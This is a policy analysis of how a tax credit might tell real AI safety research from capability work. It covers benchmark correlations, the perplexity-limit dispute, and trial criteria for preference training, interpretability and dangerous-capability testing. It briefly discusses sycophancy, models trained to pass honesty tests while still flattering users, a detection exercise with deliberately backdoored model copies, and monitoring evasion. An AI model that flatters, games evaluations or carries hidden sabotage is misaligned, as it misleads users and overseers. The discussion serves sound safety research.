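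The topic of a benchmark was a poor guide to the result. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both measure resistance to hostile input, but ANLI, which consists of questions chosen to fool older models, had a correlation of 81.5%, while the jailbreak tests had negative correlations. The bias benchmark BBQ had a correlation of −37.3% on its ambiguous questions and 76.8% on questions where the text supplies the answer. Its creators included the second set only to check reading comprehension, but some developers, including Google DeepMind, have reported it as a safety result. A tax credit for "bias and fairness" research would have to distinguish between such tests, which a list of topics can't do.

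A low correlation is not a mark of quality either. A benchmark that gave out scores at random would have a correlation near zero.

### Why a correlation cannot judge one project

Ren and colleagues compared different models, but a tax official has to judge how one project changed one model. Suppose a small, a medium and a large model score 60, 75 and 90 on a test of rejecting false claims. The rankings by size and by score match, so the correlation is 100%. A research team then finds a training method that raises the medium model's score to 85 without making the model more capable. This is a real improvement, but the ranking hasn't changed, so the correlation is still 100%.

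The opposite mistake is also possible. Resistance to jailbreaks has a low correlation with capability, but a particular method of improving it might also make the model much better at writing code.

The Brier score, one of the study's examples, measures how far a model's stated confidence is from the truth. It depends on both how often the model is right and how well its confidence matches its chance of being right. Across chat models, the score's correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, so it mostly measured accuracy. But it can still help a researcher compare two ways of adjusting a single model's confidence, because the model's accuracy may hardly change.

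The better measure for a credit is therefore to compare two versions of the same model, one trained with the new method and one without. Ren and colleagues are sceptical of relying on this practice, because researchers have often abandoned it once a benchmark became popular. Their objection is strong against a voluntary norm but weaker when a tax authority can refuse to pay anyone who doesn't submit the comparison.

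Later work has improved the capability side of the calculation. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that tracks model capability over time. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it uses item response theory, which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. A model that passes hard tests gets a high score, and a benchmark that only strong models pass gets a high difficulty rating. The method works even if not every model has taken every test, so researchers can add new benchmarks when the old ones become too easy. Anthropic has its own internal version. These indexes make the harm test more practical, but they don't provide a unit for how dangerous a model is.

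### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 two leading AI developers publicly disputed which measure of capability to use. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed common limits on how far developers may go, based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter every time, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is about 1.39 in this example.

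Developers measure the loss after pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and uses rewards to teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict text, and that most other methods only make use of that intelligence. In OpenAI's published figures, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and the company's latest models score below 0.8. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that successive drops in the score brought fluent conversation, then expert-level cybersecurity, and most recently results on open mathematical problems. Under the proposal, developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and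 monitor their models well enough. Pachocki did not propose a figure for the first limit or a start date.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan (2026) welcomes the data and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The most important is that loss does not register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

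| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any text that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but subtler ones, such as an unusual way of dividing text into units,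 would be harder to distinguish from legitimate engineering choices.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

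Besides loss, Kaplan would track capability after all training is complete, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) similarly calls for more attention to how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring is improving.

A measurement on other models supports Kaplan's main objection but also suggests that a limit would have some effect. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. At equal perplexity, capability rose 6.9 points a year on the Epoch index, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models regardless of perplexity. If the same holds for the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the rate of progress. The slowdown would probably be smaller, because developers would move people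 and computing from pretraining to stages the limit doesn't cover.

Kaplan's figures are convincing evidence against a limit based on loss alone. But Pachocki also proposed "other measurements" and acknowledged that perplexity leaves out progress made after pretraining, so the two disagree less than it appears. Larsen and colleagues share most of Kaplan's worries but still think a perplexity limit would be better than none.

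Perplexity is much less suitable for a safety credit than for an industry-wide limit. Companies measure it on different text and in different units, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so officials could not use one threshold for everyone. A more basic problem is that preference training happens after developers have measured pretraining loss, so every preference-training project would pass a harm test based on that loss, including one that made the model far more capable. An index of the finished model's abilities is a better choice.

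### Rules common to the trial criteria

The trial criteria below, including their numbers, are examples written for this report to show how such a test would work. No government or standards body has proposed them.

The criteria assume that the law names two risks: AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them, and people using AI to cause serious harm. A project fails the harm test if it raises a model's score on the Epoch index by more than one point or makes serious misuse easier. Ivanov notes that Epoch's trend for the most capable models is 16.6 points a year, so one point is about 22 days of progress. The one-point threshold is a convention, like the 40-year plant life behind the 100-gram limit, and someone who worries more about the pace of AI could argue for half a point. Whatever the threshold, the assessor would have to repeat the tests enough times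 to tell a real gain from chance.

### Training models on human preferences

In the usual form of preference training, people compare two answers from a model and choose the better one. The developer then trains the model to give more answers of the kind they chose. The draft criteria are:

- Activity: training a model on people's judgements of its answers in order to reduce a named harmful behaviour.
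- Substantial contribution: the behaviour becomes at least 20% less common than in the same model trained with the company's previous method, on test cases that the training team has not seen.
- DNSH: the model's capability score rises by no more than one point. The model does not become more willing to help with dangerous requests, and the training does not introduce another serious fault.
- Proof: the company records the target behaviour before training, keeps both versions of the model, and lets an independent assessor test them.

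Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, would be a good target. It gets worse as models become more capable, so a company cannot expect to cure it just by building a better product. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false statement in 300 of 1,000 test questions, and three companies try different kinds of training on it:

| What the raters reward | Agreement with false statements after training | Change in capability score | Result |
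|---|---|---|---|
| Candour | 210 | +0.4 | Passes |
| Useful help with coding | 295 | +4 | Fails both tests |
| Candour and useful help with coding | 200 | +3 | Fails the harm test |

With 100 questions, a fall from 30 to 21 could well be luck, but the same proportional fall with 1,000 questions, from 300 to 210, is very unlikely to be.

The company in the second row would have commercial grounds to complain, because much preference training resembles its project. The argument against subsidising such work is that people prefer clever assistants, so training a model to please them makes it cleverer, or at least better at tasks businesses pay for, such as summarising documents and completing code. The high correlations for MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena fit this argument.

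Defenders of alignment research reply that a model's ability is distinct from its aims. A highly capable system could follow an instruction to the letter and produce something nobody wanted. It could also keep its skills in an unfamiliar situation while pursuing the wrong goal. Better products would not necessarily fix either problem.

Ren and colleagues answer that, regardless of the theory, the standard alignment benchmarks do not capture these dangers. They are right about the benchmarks, and their results are a good reason not to fund everything a company calls alignment. But the results don't show that all preference training is capability work. The company in the first row reduced a behaviour that greater capability tends to make worse, and hardly changed what its model could do.

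The company in the third row has the best grounds for objecting. It reduced sycophancy more than the first company did, and its customers got a better product. Under the taxonomy's rules, a contribution cannot make up for significant harm, so the company gets nothing. It could respond by training for candour first and for coding afterwards, and claim only the cost of the first stage. That would be reasonable if the stages really are separate, because the public would pay only for the safety work. Officials could not rely on a stage's name, though, since developers use reinforcement learning to teach both coding and honesty.

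Researchers would object that an honest attempt would get no credit if it reduced sycophancy by only 10%. The strict rule is defensible for this activity because developers routinely use preference training to make products, and almost any of that training could qualify if unsuccessful attempts earned credit.

Another objection is that a company could train its model to pass the test. The model might learn to be candid about the kind of false statement that appears in such tests but still flatter users about their business plans. Using new questions each year and letting the assessor write them would help, but neither would remove the problem.

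### Interpretability research

Ren and colleagues left transparency research out of their study because it had no well-established benchmarks. The trial criteria therefore use a direct comparison between researchers who have the new method and researchers who don't:

- Activity: research that explains how processes inside a trained model produce its behaviour.
- Substantial contribution: the method helps researchers detect, predict or correct a named harmful behaviour better than a similar team that sees only the model's outputs. A sound study that shows a method does not work also qualifies.
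- DNSH: an independent reviewer finds that the main use of the results is not to make models more capable, and that publishing them would not help people remove safeguards.
- Proof: the researchers record their prediction in advance, publish the method, and give the reviewer access to the data and the model.

For example, an assessor could make 100 copies of a model and secretly train 50 of them to insert a security flaw into code for one particular customer. Two teams, only one of which has the new method, would then each have a week to pick out 45 suspicious copies. Both teams have to pick the same number, because a team that called every copy suspicious would find all 50. If the team with the method picks 40 of the altered copies and the other team picks 26, little better than the 22 or 23 expected from guessing, the method passes the contribution test.

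A study that only produces attractive diagrams of a model's internal activity would fail, because nobody can predict anything from them. A project to find the parts of a model that a company can delete to make it run faster would also fail, unless it helped to control a harmful behaviour.

The harm test is the weakest part of these criteria. An interpretability study usually leaves the model unchanged, so the model's capability score stays the same. Any effect comes later, if engineers use the findings. For example, someone who learns why a model loses track of a long document can probably design one that doesn't. A one-point limit would let nearly every study pass, so the criteria rely instead on a reviewer's forecast, on which two competent reviewers could easily disagree.

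Supporters of interpretability can reply that the research helps safety more than capability. They can argue that developers have made models much more capable without understanding them, mainly with more computing and better training, whereas it is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it is hiding its aims. The argument is plausible, but it is about the field as a whole, and a tax official has to decide on individual projects.

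Research on safeguards may also help people disable them. If researchers find the internal signal that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, they may be able to strengthen it, but someone with a downloaded copy of the model may be able to use the same finding to switch it off. The reviewer could approve a version of the paper without the details, but academic researchers would dislike this because other scientists could not repeat the work.

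The strongest opposition would come from basic researchers. Someone who studies how models represent numbers may have no harmful behaviour to name, although the findings might become important in five years. The taxonomy similarly excludes much early climate research by requiring a high level of technical readiness. Naming a behaviour is easier than demonstrating a technology in realistic conditions, but the requirement would still exclude some good science and tempt researchers to add a sentence about deception to every funding claim. Ren and colleagues list grant applications as one of three causes of safetywashing, along with public relations and the habit of counting anything from a safety team as safety work.

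### Testing for dangerous capabilities

A test does not make a model safer unless somebody acts on the result. In the taxonomy's terms, testing is an enabling activity, and the trial criteria are built around the decision it enables:

- Activity: testing whether a model could help someone cause a specified serious harm, such as a biological attack or a large cyberattack, or could evade its developer's monitoring.
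- Substantial contribution: before the test, the developer states which results would delay a release or require stronger safeguards. The testers make a serious effort to find the ability, including practical tasks, repeated attempts and a version of the model without its safeguards.
- DNSH: the work does not add dangerous abilities to any model that people outside the test can use, and the testers keep hazardous details confidential.
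- Proof: a dated plan, complete records of the tests, and a report to a public body that can repeat a sample of them.

The payment should not depend on whether the testers find anything. They would have a reason to exaggerate if only alarming results earned payment, and a reason not to look very hard if only reassuring ones did.

The requirement for practical tasks follows from the figures for WMDP, a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A model's score gets worse as it answers more of them correctly. The correlations between score and general capability were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. Using WMDP is not safetywashing, because a company cannot improve its score by building a more capable model. But the strong correlations mean that anyone who knows a model's general capability can already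 make a good guess at how much hazardous knowledge it has. A developer that only runs the questions therefore learns little and would fail the contribution test.

The questions are more useful for checking whether a safeguard works. If a developer tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and the model then answers fewer questions correctly but keeps its general capability, that is evidence of success. A more ambitious project might compare how well beginners plan laboratory work with the model and with a search engine. That project would pass if the developer had promised to postpone the release if the beginners using the model did much better.

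Tests that a company runs after release, with no stated consequences, would not qualify. Neither would a test for which the company decided what level counted as dangerous after seeing the result.

Developers would object to the advance commitment, because an unexpected result may be ambiguous and they would want to use their judgement. The criteria could allow them to depart from the plan if they publish the reason, but then the commitment would be weaker. Independent testers can't promise that a developer will delay a release, so it might be enough for them to deliver the results to the developer and the public body before the release date.

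Security experts would worry that assessors could leak the records submitted as proof. To find out whether a model can help make a weapon, testers may have to write down what useful help looks like, and each additional assessor who sees those records adds to the risk. The public body would need secure facilities and staff with security clearance, which an ordinary tax office does not have.

The testers' own methods could also fail the harm test. Testers sometimes have to train a copy of the model on dangerous material to find out what a determined attacker could do with it. The criteria permit this if the copy is used only for the test. The same work would fail if the company later used the copy in a product or published the training data.

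### The dispute over Anthropic's fellows

Experienced people disagree about whether real projects count as safety work, as well as invented ones. Anthropic runs a fellows programme in which researchers spend months on AI safety projects under a mentor. Critics on an online forum complained that some of the resulting papers were about capabilities. A defender of the programme did not mind if about one in six projects was not mainly about safety and another one in six served both safety and capabilities.

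The defender argued that research often departs from its original plan. Some of the disputed work came from a long-running effort to study inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task than smaller ones. The effort began at FAR AI, a safety research organisation, and the defender considered it strongly connected to safety. The defender thought fellows who spend months on such a project and find something interesting but unrelated to safety should be able to publish it, particularly since the safety findings would otherwise go unpublished too.

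The defender also thought that the effect on capabilities was too small to matter much, because companies invest roughly 30 times more in capabilities than in safety. On that estimate, if a third of all safety spending went to capability work, it would add only about 1% to what companies already spend on capabilities. This gives a sense of scale, but money is an imperfect measure of effect, because a single good idea from a small team can change how every company trains its models.

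One critic objected mainly to the programme's name and saw it as a clear case of safetywashing. The critic argued that people who apply to a safety programme would want to know in advance that they might work on something else. The defender replied that at least four of every six projects, and arguably 5.25, were aimed at safety, and that the paper with two uses was openly presented as capability work.

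Much of the argument was then about motives. The defender and another participant, who knew some of the researchers, thought that an accusation of safetywashing implied bad intent, and were confident that the researchers sincerely cared about safety. They thought that if the work was misguided, an honest mistake was the simpler explanation. A critic answered that safetywashing could happen without any intent, because with billions of dollars at stake, researchers at an AI company can gradually come to believe whatever suits their employer. The critic said outsiders should therefore be as cautious about their results as about a tobacco company's research on cigarette safety.

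A tax authority would not have to judge whether researchers are sincere. Under the trial criteria, a method that made a model four points more capable would fail and one that halved a dangerous behaviour could pass, whatever the researcher's motives. The critic's point about incentives still matters for proving that work qualifies. It is a good reason to have someone outside the company decide, because staff may classify their own work generously without noticing.

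The inverse scaling work would do badly under the trial criteria for a different reason. It is not preference training, interpretability or a test for dangerous capabilities, so it would be ineligible, however useful, until somebody wrote an entry for it. Officials could avoid this with a broad entry for "other safety research", but that would bring back the disagreement the forum could not resolve.

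The cost also depends on whether officials assess the whole programme or each project. Suppose six projects cost $200,000 each and the credit is 25%. If officials approve the whole programme because its stated purpose is safety, they pay $300,000. If they approve only the four projects that both sides would probably accept, they pay $200,000. Under the defender's figure of 5.25 projects, they would pay $262,500. Approving the whole programme is cheaper to administer and lets researchers follow an unexpected result, but assessing each project makes it harder for the company to include ordinary product research under the same name.
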